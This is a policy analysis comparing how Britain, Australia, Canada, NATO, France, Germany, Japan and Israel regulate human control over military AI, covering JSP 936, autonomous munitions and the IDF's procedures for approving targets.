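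It also argues more generally that limits set early in a project would be "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". It compares AI to electricity, saying that engineers planning a large system do not start by asking whether electricity will make it unsafe, but deal with hazards through design, manufacture and use. This comparison suits a program that orders spare parts better than it suits a weapon, because electricity does not affect whom a weapon attacks.

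The ministry's default is to combine people and machines in teams, and it writes that a more autonomous system is not necessarily a more capable one. It also argues that speed and accuracy often do not require giving software "problematic levels of discretion or judgement". For example, a drone might fly itself to an area and keep its camera on a vehicle while an officer decides whether to attack.

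### What JSP 936 requires

The UK Ministry of Defence issued the current public version of Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive to all ministry staff. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice. The published text is nearly complete, but the ministry has replaced references to some internal policies with a placeholder.

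The British directive, JSP 936, covers much more than weapons, including object recognition in surveillance systems, software that proposes courses of action to commanders, and language models used in personnel departments. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. A targeting program that only produces a list for an officer would therefore fall under JSP 936, whereas the main American directive exempts software that is not part of a weapon.

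A team that wanted to build the circling munition described above would first have to assess its ethical risks. The team would rate how likely and how serious each harm would be, and the overall rating would determine who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers by exception |
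| Major | A body covering all of defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry running the project, such as one of the services |

For every agreed context of use, the team must then state where context-appropriate human involvement occurs and who is ultimately accountable. It must analyse how tasks are split between people and software, to show that people remain in control of the weapon's effects. It must also limit the munition's behaviour by place, time or function. If the forces later want to use the munition somewhere new, they must re-examine the form of control. The directive adds duties on testing and requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. If a deployed system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until the appropriate officials have reviewed it.

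The written statement is the most useful of these duties for enforcing the policy, because it lets an investigator compare what happened with what the team promised. If the statement allows the munition only over open desert and a unit releases it over a town, the unit has plainly broken the rule. Without a statement, an officer could claim after a bad strike that whatever human involvement there had been was appropriate.

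The approval system is weaker than it looks because the rating should reflect residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards are "in place and working as intended". A munition that could kill many civilians may get a moderate rating if its designers expect a geographic limit to contain it, and the service that wants the weapon can then approve it. The ministry singles out AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, for special attention, but whether such projects must be referred to its central AI policy unit also depends on the level of ethical risk.

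Staff can depart from the directive's requirements when they cannot meet them, as long as they assess and manage the added risk. In a covering note, the ministry says the directive is in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many supporting tools were still in development. The ministry also refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system performs a task, and that designers can probably make most concepts comply by changing the system or how people use it.

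Britain's Ministry of Defence used the word "meaningful" only in passing in 2022, but in 2024 it wrote that its policy rests on "meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate involvement. This change may prove important. However, adopting the campaigners' phrase did not settle how much control is enough.

### British spending and partnerships since 2025

The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 gave Britain's armed forces a strong reason to move quickly. It promised a tenfold increase in lethality over ten years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. It also planned £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web. In *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the London defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia describes the web as a structure that must connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across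 land, air and sea. He considers the concept strong but says its success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus.

The Army's part of this work is further along. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies for a four-year contract linked to Asgard, a programme meant to help troops find and strike targets faster and at longer range. The companies will work on the "decide" stage, between detecting a target and attacking it. JSP 936 applies because this is decision-support software.

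Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military* argues that the drive for lethality puts at risk the human judgement that the rules of distinction and precautions require. The effect on judgement depends largely on how commanders use the time that software saves. An officer who gets a possible target ten minutes earlier could spend those minutes checking for civilians, or headquarters could expect ten times as many decisions. A goal defined by lethality favours the second option because it rewards a larger number of strikes.

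After the review, the UK Ministry of Defence set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to field AI across the front line, as it announced in *Putting artificial intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK defence*. The Defence Investment Plan then allocated more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The plan also describes a new Uncrewed Systems Centre, which will support the Digital Targeting Web. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* places the centre in Swindon.

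Two partnerships followed under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 24 August 2026 he signed an agreement making Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data. In return, Ukraine gets British research and development. On 22 September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, meant to help the two countries' forces work together and to protect critical infrastructure.

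Under JSP 936, the responsible senior officer "must" be satisfied that foreign AI and related data meet British policy before Britain uses them. When Britain supplies AI to partners, the officer only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that they will use it in line with that policy. Ukraine could therefore lawfully use British technology in ways that Britain's own forces would have to justify or avoid.

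Imported models may also be difficult to check. War on the Rocks reports that British evaluators' access to American companies' most advanced models depends on trust and goodwill, and that some policymakers worry about a "kill switch" that would cut off systems in military use. An officer cannot give a well-founded assurance about a model if its maker withholds the necessary information. Refusing the model could leave British forces without a tool their main ally relies on, so there will be pressure to accept weak evidence.

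### The report that Britain may let machines choose targets

The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported on 30 May 2026 that Britain might allow such strikes. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) relayed the story on 1 June, and a blog post, *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), quoted it the next day and named Charles Clover as the reporter.

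The strongest evidence in the newspaper's report is an interview with Al Carns, then the armed forces minister. He said there must always be a human in the loop, but then said it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping one in. He added that some British missiles could already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them, and insisted that his views fitted current policy. The newspaper also reported that some unnamed officials wanted human involvement to become optional.

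In the interview, a minister was open to machines selecting targets in exceptional circumstances, but the Financial Times did not report a decision, a draft policy or a date for one. In February the government had begun a review of the regulations on uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, which it wanted "updated to be fit for the current era of threat". The newspaper did not report that the review would change the rule on targets.

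Britain's 2022 policy never required a person to choose each target, and it expressly allows control through parameters set beforehand. Semafor therefore overstated the existing rule when it wrote that officials were considering lifting requirements for humans always to choose targets. Carns also has a good case that his position is consistent with the policy, at least for a weapon that an officer has limited by area, time and type of target. But making human involvement optional, as the unnamed officials reportedly wanted, would contradict the policy's central sentence.

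Jessica Dorsey, an international law specialist at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions could put "significant pressure" on the legal frameworks for responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. The newspaper also reported, citing legal experts, that no British commitment explicitly bans this. The government could therefore change its position by rewriting its own policy. The ministry has promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026, but no replacement for the 2022 wording is publicly known.

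### Australia and Canada

Australia describes human control as a series of checks. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it set out a "System of Control" that runs from law and design through testing and training to the rules for a particular operation. Under this system, many people have already made decisions about what an autonomous weapon can do before a commander launches it. Australia explains well why control need not rest with one operator at one moment. But it sets no minimum for any of the checks, so it is hard to say how weak one could become before the whole system failed.

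The country adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026, and critics fault it for giving little detail on implementation. This complaint is more serious for a flexible standard than for a fixed one. An officer can follow a rule such as "a person must approve every attack" without a manual. When the amount of oversight depends on the case, the standard consists mostly of the instructions for deciding cases, including the legal review of new weapons.

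Canada's Department of National Defence and Armed Forces published a strategy in 2024 for using AI throughout their organisation by 2030. One of its five lines of effort deals with ethics, law and trust, but the strategy contains no orders about particular weapons. The government had already promised in its 2017 defence policy to maintain "appropriate human involvement" in the use of military capabilities that can exert lethal force, without defining "appropriate".

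In December 2019 the Canadian prime minister also pointed towards a stricter rule, instructing his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. The instruction concerned diplomacy and did not limit what the Canadian forces could buy. The 2017 promise still leaves officials to judge each weapon.

### NATO's principles of responsible use

NATO published a summary of its first AI strategy in October 2021, but not the full text. The summary's six principles are lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Two directly concern the human role. The responsibility principle requires members to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with people clearly responsible. The governability principle requires systems to allow "appropriate human-machine interaction"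 and give people ways to intervene, such as switching a system off when it behaves in unintended ways.

The July 2024 revision changed these principles less than the rest of the strategy. Allies considered generative AI and its use by adversaries for disinformation. They also planned an alliance-wide network for testing AI. NATO again released a summary.

NATO members committed to ensuring that the AI they develop or consider for deployment follows the six principles. This political commitment covers AI in national forces as well as in NATO's own bodies. It does not require a person to approve an attack, forbid any type of weapon or set a minimum level of supervision. The published text also does not oblige members to report on their weapons, submit to inspections or accept a penalty for falling short. It allows them to use national procedures for certification.

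A government that wants the principles to bind its forces therefore has to write them into its own orders. Britain has done something close to this. Its Ministry of Defence describes its own five principles as closely aligned with NATO's, and JSP 936 attaches compulsory duties to them. Britain also supports NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which in late 2024 was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could give allies a common test before they share a system, but only if governments agree to use it and to show each other the results.

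### Scaling oversight to risk, and the trouble with enforcing it

The best argument for scaling oversight is that human attention is scarce, and scaling lets a ministry assign its best lawyers, testers and commanders where mistakes would kill the most people. If a headquarters had to scrutinize a program that routes fuel trucks as closely as one that proposes air strikes, officers would have less time for the strikes. Weapons also differ in the oversight they need. A gun that shoots down missiles over open water needs a well-trained crew and a reliable off switch, while an attack on a vehicle near a market needs someone to check for civilians.

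An officer can also satisfy a fixed rule without exercising much control. One who approves a hundred targets an hour complies with a rule that a person must approve every attack. War on the Rocks warns of such rubber-stamping and distinguishes nominal review from informed human control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at Britain's defence laboratory, considers human involvement throughout a system's life, not just at the moment of attack.

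The objection is that almost any arrangement can be called appropriate to its context. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *Killing By Code*, calls the British wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and says nobody can know how it will operate in practice. With the circling munition described earlier, the ministry can cite supervision if the operator can see the target, the area and time limits if the radio link fails, and the officer who judged those limits adequate if the area turns out to contain civilians. The attack may still have broken the law of war, but it is hard to identify when it breached the policy on human involvement.

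Since 2024, Britain has required staff to record where people exercise control over a system and to examine that control again before using the system in a new context. Calling its oversight "meaningless" therefore goes too far. But these requirements are procedural. A team could meet all of them and still settle on very little human involvement, and the public would probably not see the statement that justified it.

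Rules that vary oversight with context can be more specific than this. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers civilian decisions, sorts systems into four levels of impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. It excludes national security systems, and deciding on a benefit claim is much simpler than fighting a battle, but a defence ministry could still publish similar levels. The ministry might let a supervised system shoot down missiles without approval for each shot, but require an officer to approve any attack on people. Britain already has the risk ratings for such a scheme. They currently determine which official signs off a project, while each project team proposes how much human involvement is enough.

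## France, Germany and Japan: no fully autonomous lethal weapons

France, Germany and Japan are bringing AI into their armed forces, and all three governments have said they do not want lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control. How much this rules out depends on what each government means by "fully autonomous". The circling munition from the earlier sections, which finds its own target inside an area that an officer has chosen, counts as autonomous under the American directive, but it is not clear that any of these three governments would have to call it fully autonomous.

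### France: the difference between fully and partially autonomous

In April 2019 Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, said in a speech on military AI that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine operating fully autonomously and beyond any human control. The ministry's AI task force took the same position in its report that September. The report names seven fields for AI: decision support, intelligence, combat in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles share data, robotics, cyber operations, logistics and maintenance, and administration and health care. France thus ruled out one possible result of a broad programme, on which the ministry planned to spend about €100 million a year.

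Neither the speech nor the report settled what counts as "fully autonomous". Parly put that question to the Defence Ethics Committee, a new advisory body of civilians and officers, which answered in an April 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. The committee called a lethal weapon fully autonomous if it meets two conditions. It must be programmed so that it can change its own operating rules, including those for attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use, and it must be able to make decisions and act on them without any assessment of the situation by military commanders.

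The committee defines a partially autonomous lethal weapon as one to which commanders delegate particular tasks after assessing the situation themselves. These tasks can include identifying, classifying, intercepting and attacking targets. Commanders remain responsible, must set limits of time and place, and must have technical safeguards against failure and misuse.

France clearly permits the circling munition, because an officer has studied the situation and set the area, the hour and the type of launcher to attack, and the software cannot change those limits. France thus calls "partially autonomous" much of what the Pentagon calls autonomous. For this munition, the two countries differ mainly in vocabulary, though a reader who compared only the labels would conclude that France forbids what the United States allows.

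The French definition of a fully autonomous weapon is hard to meet because both conditions must apply. A weapon with fixed software can never meet it, however long the weapon searches and however little its commander knows about what it will find. A weapon that learns during a mission might also be permitted if its new rules stay within the framework that the commander set. How much this restricts the weapon depends on the framework, which could be as narrow as "enemy rocket launchers in this valley until noon" or so wide that it would hardly be a limit, such as "military vehicles in the theatre of operations".

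The committee rejected fully autonomous weapons because they would break the chain of command and conflict with the French constitutional principle that the state must have free use of its armed forces. It also argued that nobody could be confident the weapons would comply with the law of war, and that using them would be contrary to the ethics of the military profession. It accepted partially autonomous weapons under certain conditions and recommended that research into autonomy continue, partly so that France could defend itself against an enemy that did not observe the same limits.

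The opinion is advisory, so a minister can set it aside without going to parliament. It has still shaped how other governments understand the French position. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) cites the opinion and describes the French ministry as opposing research and development of fully autonomous lethal weapon systems.

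### France's AI agency and the designation of June 2026

In 2024 the French defence ministry brought its AI work together in a dedicated agency, the Ministerial Agency for Artificial Intelligence in Defence. On 19 June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, the defence minister, opened the agency's facility in Bruz, Brittany, where she designated the military use of AI an "essential security interest". Erkul Dayanç (2026) of the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that Vautrin said the decision puts AI "at the same level as deterrence, intelligence or cryptography".

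The designation mainly changes how the ministry buys AI. European law normally requires governments to open large contracts to competition, with exceptions for essential security interests. The ministry can now use those exceptions to buy AI from suppliers it trusts, including start-ups. Vautrin expects some purchases to take weeks instead of months. The ministry said it needed the change to prepare for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030.

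It also defined military AI as AI built into systems "capable of using or suppressing force", and placed it under tighter security requirements and state oversight from design to deployment. Through this oversight, the ministry wants to keep control of its systems and limit its dependence on foreign companies, so an official might check where a model was trained and who can update it. These checks don't determine whether an officer sees a target before a weapon strikes it. The new agency will oversee how the ministry applies the policy, and further mechanisms will follow.

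Erkul Dayanç reports no change to the 2019 refusal or the committee's definitions, but faster purchasing may make them harder to apply. If the ministry buys a drone in six weeks, someone has to determine within that time whether its software can alter its own targeting rules. The ministry can apply the committee's distinction only if it can inspect the software well enough to tell.

### Germany: a political commitment that became narrower

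Germany's governing parties have stated its refusal in their coalition agreements. In 2018, the parties that formed Angela Merkel's last government rejected autonomous weapon systems removed from human control and wanted them outlawed worldwide. The parties in Olaf Scholz's coalition repeated the commitment in 2021 but added two qualifications, rejecting *lethal* autonomous weapon systems that are *completely* removed from human control.

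The words added in 2021 narrow the scope of the text. Under the 2018 wording, a critic could argue that a munition is removed from human control once it has flown out of radio range. Under the 2021 wording, the government can reply that the removal is not complete, because an officer chose the area and the time. The newer text also does not cover a jamming drone that attacks only electronics, because it is not lethal. Coalition agreements are contracts between political parties that have no legal force and lapse with the government that signed them.

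*Artificial Intelligence in Land Forces*, a 2019 position paper by the German army's concepts and capabilities development centre, sets out the army's own view. It covers upgrades to existing equipment, new weapons, and the management of personnel, supplies and training. The paper adopts the government's rejection of lethal weapons outside human control but leaves the army free to use a great deal of other automation. As a position paper from one service, it is not binding on the air force, the navy or even the army's own units. Gray and Ertan evidently did not count it as a national strategy in their 2021 survey.

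Germany already accepts automation in air defence, where its crews operate Patriot, an American missile system with an automatic mode. Neither coalition agreement gives a reason to withdraw such a system, since people set it up and supervise it. Munitions that search for vehicles on land are harder cases, and the German texts contain nothing about them as detailed as the French committee's two conditions.

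In Geneva, Germany and France have jointly backed a ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulation of other autonomous weapons. Germany repeated this position in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The submission predates Friedrich Merz's government, which took office in May 2025, so it does not show whether the current government also rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons. A German officer looking for a current national rule on a new munition would have to rely on the law of war, the legal review of weapons and a diplomatic position.

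### Japan's refusal and the weapons it still allows

Japan has put more of its position into public instructions than Germany has. On 2 July 2024, then defence minister Minoru Kihara announced the ministry's first basic policy on AI (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024*, 2024). The policy, *防衛省AI活用推進基本方針* (roughly, "Basic Policy on Promoting the Use of AI"; Japan Ministry of Defense, 2024), gives two main reasons for adopting AI: warfare is changing quickly, and the country's shrinking population leaves the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, short of recruits.

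The ministry chose seven fields for AI, including the detection and identification of targets, command and control, and uncrewed vehicles. It wanted AI to improve targeting and suggest possible courses of action to commanders. It also planned to use AI to steer uncrewed vehicles and decide their actions, so that they could operate more autonomously. In the chapter on research, the ministry repeated Japan's declaration that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

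This statement covers only development. A government with no intention of developing a weapon might still buy one, and an intention can change without anyone breaking a rule. Japan took a broader position in its May 2024 paper for the UN, arguing that states should not allow the development or use of such weapons. But it addressed that argument to the international community and did not order its own forces to follow it.

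The 2025 guideline on research and development is closer to an order. It says staff "should comply with" it when they plan and run projects, and it turns the refusal into a test, Requirement A-2, which a project fails if the weapon has lethal force and "operates completely without human involvement". The ministry explains that such a weapon does not involve an appropriate level of human judgement and cannot operate within a responsible chain of human command. If reviewers find at the concept stage that a project fails, the ministry cancels it.

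The phrase "appropriate level of human judgment" is almost the same as the American one, and the Japanese ministry does not define it either. Read literally, the English translation of the ministry's explanation describes a weapon that lacks both sufficient human judgement and a proper chain of command, so a weapon that lacks only the first might not fit the description. The reviewers' checklist is stricter because the concept must both allow for human judgement and ensure operation within a chain of command. A careful reviewer would follow the checklist, but the circling munition could still pass if officials considered the officer's choice of area and time an appropriate level of judgement.

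The ministry's own officials do the screening, and The Japan Times reported that objectivity therefore remained a key challenge. The guideline covers only research and development, mainly of prototypes. A finished munition that Japan bought from an American company would not go through this review, although the law of war would govern its use. The ministry says A-2 reflects Japan's "current policy stance" and will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan wants to follow.

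In the same guideline, the ministry writes that weapons with autonomy can reduce human error and save labour, provided that people remain involved. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2025) lists research on AI for drones, an uncrewed combat support vessel, a long-endurance underwater vehicle and a ground vehicle system, with work on the vessel planned until 2030. Purchases are also growing. According to *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2026), the fiscal 2026 budget includes ¥100.1 billion for uncrewed systems, whose planned uses include targeting and attack.

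### From human involvement to human responsibility

Japan's Defence AI Vision of 27 November 2026 again rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but changes the general wording on the role of humans. According to a Kyodo report carried by The Straits Times, the ministry has strengthened its language on human oversight from "human involvement must be ensured" to "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility".

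Kyodo used "must" in translating the ministry's 2024 sentence on human involvement, but the Japanese was milder. A closer translation would be that staff should bear in mind the need to ensure human involvement. The Decoder, a German technology news site, translated it that year as "human involvement in its use should be ensured". The ministry drew the idea from Japan's civilian AI principles and applied it to every use of AI, from translating documents to finding targets. The ministry did not say when a person had to be involved or what that person had to know.

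| Text | What it covers | Wording on the human role | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy, July 2024 | All AI in the ministry and the forces | "human involvement must be ensured" (Kyodo's translation) | Policy; full text public |
| Research guideline, 2025 | Research and development, mainly prototypes | "appropriate level of human judgment" | Staff "should comply"; full text public |
| Defence AI Vision, November 2026 | AI use by ministry staff and the forces | "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" (Kyodo's translation) | Policy; implementation plan to follow |

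A duty to involve people is different from a statement that people bear responsibility. If a headquarters let software send drones against any ship it classified as hostile, with nobody checking the classification, an inspector could object under the 2024 wording that the headquarters had not ensured human involvement in those attacks. Under the new headline sentence, the admiral who approved the arrangement could answer, quite possibly truthfully, that he held ultimate command throughout and accepts responsibility for the result, even though this would make the ships' crews no safer.

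The word "ultimate" also leaves unclear how far up the chain of command the responsible human may be. It suits a commander's position, since admirals do not choose every target in person, but a prime minister has ultimate command, in some sense, over everything the forces do. Taken alone, the new sentence assigns responsibility more clearly than the old one but may constrain the use of AI less.

The rest of the Vision changes that assessment somewhat. The first of its five principles is that humans hold both judgement and responsibility, as quoted by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026). A person has to exercise judgement before an attack. The ministry's principles also come with a warning against blindly accepting AI recommendations. Both go beyond "human involvement", which an officer could satisfy by rubber-stamping a list of targets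 with hardly any judgement.

The ministry's 2024 policy already contained versions of these ideas. A footnote listed, as an example of basic knowledge for staff, that AI can invent facts and that a person needs to make the final judgement. The policy also quoted civilian guidance on excessive reliance on automated systems. The Vision makes this material part of the ministry's own principles, which gives trainers and inspectors something firmer to cite. This modestly tightens the rules for software that proposes targets, but the refusal and Requirement A-2 remain the more specific limits on weapons that select targets themselves.

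Any practical constraint will come from what Japan's defence ministry writes next. Shinjiro Koizumi, the defence minister, said the ministry would quickly draw up an implementation plan and turn it into actual projects, according to *Nhật Bản công bố "Tầm nhìn AI Quốc phòng"*, a report by Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV. He also said people must set goals, command and bear responsibility. If the plan specifies how long an officer should have to examine a proposed target, or which attacks need a named approver, it will make the principle of human judgement more specific than the Vision does.

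The plan will also have to serve Japan's wish for faster military decisions. In September the ministry published an analysis of the war between the American-Israeli side and Iran. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), it concluded that Japan's forces must keep pace with American decision-making, which AI had helped to accelerate in the choice of targets. The government planned to reflect this in its three main security documents by the end of the year. Koizumi has been open about the possibility of further changes. Explaining in mid-November why a policy barely two years old needed replacing, he told reporters, "We will not hesitate to make a necessary revision", as Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* reported. Later revisions could loosen or tighten the text.

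### Is the limit worth stating?

The ethical case for a stated limit is that leaving the whole decision to kill to a machine wrongs the person it kills, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. A soldier can recognise that a target is trying to surrender, refuse an unlawful order and later account for a decision, while software has no understanding of death and bears no guilt. The French committee's appeal to military ethics is related, since officers who send out a weapon and take no further interest in whom it kills have abandoned part of their professional duty.

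Someone who cares only about results will find this unconvincing, because if a machine killed fewer civilians than people do, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. But they would need evidence that the machine does better in the conditions of a particular war, and past performance is least useful for predicting the behavior of a weapon that can rewrite its own rules.

Governments also have political reasons to state the limit. Parliaments and voters can hold a minister to a public promise, and a government that wants to break it has to explain itself. Allies and companies learn what to expect. The Japanese ministry made this argument for its 2024 policy, hoping that openness about its plans would win understanding at home and abroad and make it easier for businesses to work with the forces. Setting the limit early also helps because cancelling a concept on paper costs far less than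 cancelling a finished weapon that a service has started to rely on.

A sceptic can say that the governments have given up nothing they wanted. No commander would want a missile that might reclassify friendly trucks as targets. Any general, whatever his views on ethics, would share the French committee's objection that such weapons would break the chain of command. The weapons that armies do want, such as munitions that search an area for vehicles or drones that finish an attack after losing their radio link, can all be classed as partially autonomous or as subject to some human involvement.

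France, Germany and Japan's rejection of fully autonomous lethal weapons does little to restrict the use of today's weapons. It would not necessarily stop an officer from releasing a loitering munition near a village, even if he had no way of learning that a bus had entered the area since launch. The law of war might forbid that attack, but it would apply whether or not a country had rejected full autonomy.

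The claim that no commander would ever want the excluded weapons is less secure. A commander could badly want them if the navy were losing a war because the enemy kept disguising its landing ships as freighters and jamming every radio link. Drones that could learn new disguises during the mission and add them to their own target lists might sink more of those ships, but they would also be much more likely to sink a real freighter.

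The French definition would make a difference here if the commander had set a narrow framework and the drones could go beyond it without a fresh human assessment. The Japanese test is less predictable, because reviewers would have to decide whether the order to launch was enough human involvement. The German wording is similarly open to interpretation, since the same order could show that people had not lost control "completely". Of the three, the French committee's wording is the clearest for an engineer, who must not build a weapon that can extend its own rules of attack beyond the limits its commander has set.

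## Israel: people approve the targets that AI proposes

Israel's public statements on human oversight mostly concern software that proposes targets, not weapons that choose them. According to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), software may suggest that a building should be examined, but a trained analyst must determine whether it is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding, and an operational commander then decides whether to attack. A standing procedure sets these requirements, whatever tools the analyst uses. The IDF has publicly described the procedure but has not published it.

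### The data and AI strategy of 2022

The IDF unveiled its strategy at AI Week, a conference that Tel Aviv University held online from 7 to 9 February 2022, according to the university's *AI Week 2022 Draws over 5,000* (2022). The defence news site C4ISRNET based its report on a senior official it could not name because of the sensitivity of the post. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals its artificial intelligence war data ‘factory’* covered a presentation at the same event by Brigadier General Aviad Dagan, then head of the IDF's Digital Transformation Administration. Dagan said the chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, had approved the strategy a few weeks earlier. The abstract of a later talk by Dagan, *Data & AI as Weapons*, dates the release to mid-2022, so the document may have come out some months after the announcement.

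The unnamed official said the general staff had cleared an unclassified version of the strategy, which the IDF wanted for discussions with industry, universities and foreign partners. That version does not seem to be on public websites in English or Hebrew, so outsiders know the strategy almost entirely from officers' remarks.

The official described it as the IDF's first AI plan to cover several branches and commands, and said the changes would affect the ground forces, the air force and the navy. The IDF wanted to use AI systematically rather than in a few separate systems. Software would combine data from sensors in the air, on land and at sea into one picture shared by all forces. The general staff would see more of the data and have experts to explain it, while a soldier at the front would get a much simpler version, since a thousand points of interest would be useless to someone under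 fire. A new central AI department would carry out the plan.

Dagan's example came closer to the use of force. Software would combine the signs of an enemy's presence, identify the enemy, check which units were in range and how much fuel their drones had left, and quickly send the best targeting order.

The strategy was part of a wider reform that included Momentum, the multi-year plan that the IDF announced in 2020, in which digital transformation was central. Momentum was also meant to use AI to greatly enlarge the IDF's "target bank", its stock of targets prepared for attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer*. *Military Artificial Intelligence and Israel's National Security* (2022), published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, interprets the strategy, Momentum and the IDF's Operational Concept for Victory together as evidence of how Israel expects AI to transform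 war. The officials at the conference made more practical claims about speed, efficiency and flexibility.

They said little about human control. "Where we are at this moment, we always have a person supervising," the unnamed official told C4ISRNET, adding that it was hard to speculate about the future. Israel Today's *Data is a Weapon, and Artificial Intelligence is the X-Factor* quoted Dagan as saying that decisions "will continue to be made by humans". That differs from supervision, which may only put a person on the loop rather than in it. C4ISRNET's reporter wrote that officials wanted a human to approve any decisions, but the official's own words are weaker and describe current practice without promising to keep it.

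The official also said that AI would help avoid collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. According to the official, the IDF always aimed to keep such damage low, and "keeping that as a constant, and doing a lot more" required advanced algorithms. It is unclear from the remark whether the constant is the expected harm from each strike or the total harm. If it is the harm from each strike, an army that uses AI to carry out twice as many strikes will cause about twice as much harm in total.

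### One target, from suggestion to strike

The rules on who approves a target come from a different document, a standard operating procedure of the IDF's Intelligence Directorate. The IDF (2024) described this procedure most fully in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement from June 2024, last updated on 19 October 2026. The statement denies press reports that two tools, Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender, select targets by themselves. It also says the procedure binds all intelligence officers and is part of their training.

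In a hypothetical case, an intercepted call mentions the address of a workshop in Gaza, satellite images show lorries arriving there at night, and a captured document lists it as a store. Habsora, which combines large amounts of intelligence from separate datasets, suggests that an analyst examine the building. Under the procedure, this suggestion alone can never make the workshop a target.

The analyst looks at the call, the images and the document, adds other relevant information, and forms an independent view. The procedure's legal test is whether the workshop, by its nature, location, purpose or use, makes an effective contribution to military action. The analyst should drop the suggestion if the lorries were delivering flour, but if they were delivering rockets, the analyst can identify the workshop as a military objective and send it to an authorised intelligence officer for approval.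 For a person, the test is whether they belong to an organised armed group or directly participate in hostilities, and an entry in the Lavender database is not enough to establish either.

After the intelligence officer approves a target, a strike still needs further approval. *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (Mimran and Dahan, 2024) describes a "target room" in which legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review a proposed target and sometimes reject it. An engineer might warn, for instance, that a bomb large enough to destroy the workshop would also bring down the house next door. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, weighing military, political, humanitarian and legal considerations.

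The IDF says that before each strike, the staff must still take precautions and assess proportionality for that strike separately. They could not, for example, set a single acceptable number of civilian deaths for attacks on all rocket stores.

On paper, the Israeli rule puts several people in the loop. It also covers the kind of software that the American directive on autonomous weapons exempts, because it applies to the identification of a target, whether the first lead came from Habsora, an informer or an analyst's own reading.

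The IDF says the analyst considers the sources behind a suggestion, and additional sources "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could apparently confirm the workshop from the same three items that Habsora used. Rechecking those items would catch a mistake in how the software combined them, but not a false entry in the captured document. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which a second look at the same data could miss.

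The IDF's statement also discusses only two tools, both used to identify targets. Later in the process, Fire Factory calculates how much ammunition a strike needs, ranks targets and proposes a timetable, and Fire Weaver, made by the Israeli company Rafael, picks which unit should fire. The commander's decision is meant to cover these stages too, but the IDF does not explain how much of the software's reasoning the commander sees. For example, if the program moved an attack on the workshop from midnight, when it was empty, to noon, the commander who had approved the midnight attack would want to know.

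### Why Israeli lawyers want a person to decide

An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2026) argues that nothing in law justifies an AI system that targets people or objects without human involvement. The law of war judges an attack by what a reasonable military commander would have done, and the article takes this to mean a human commander. It also favors human involvement because people improve decisions, make them more legitimate in the eyes of the public, and can answer for mistakes, and because, in the view of some, a machine that decides alone violates the dignity of its victims.

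The legal argument supports some human role but does not show that a person must approve each target. A court could apply the same standard to a commander who launched an autonomous weapon, by asking whether a reasonable commander would have launched it at that place and time. The American approach depends on this possibility. The Israeli procedure requires more than the reasonable-commander standard does, so the IDF could loosen the procedure and still claim to respect the law.

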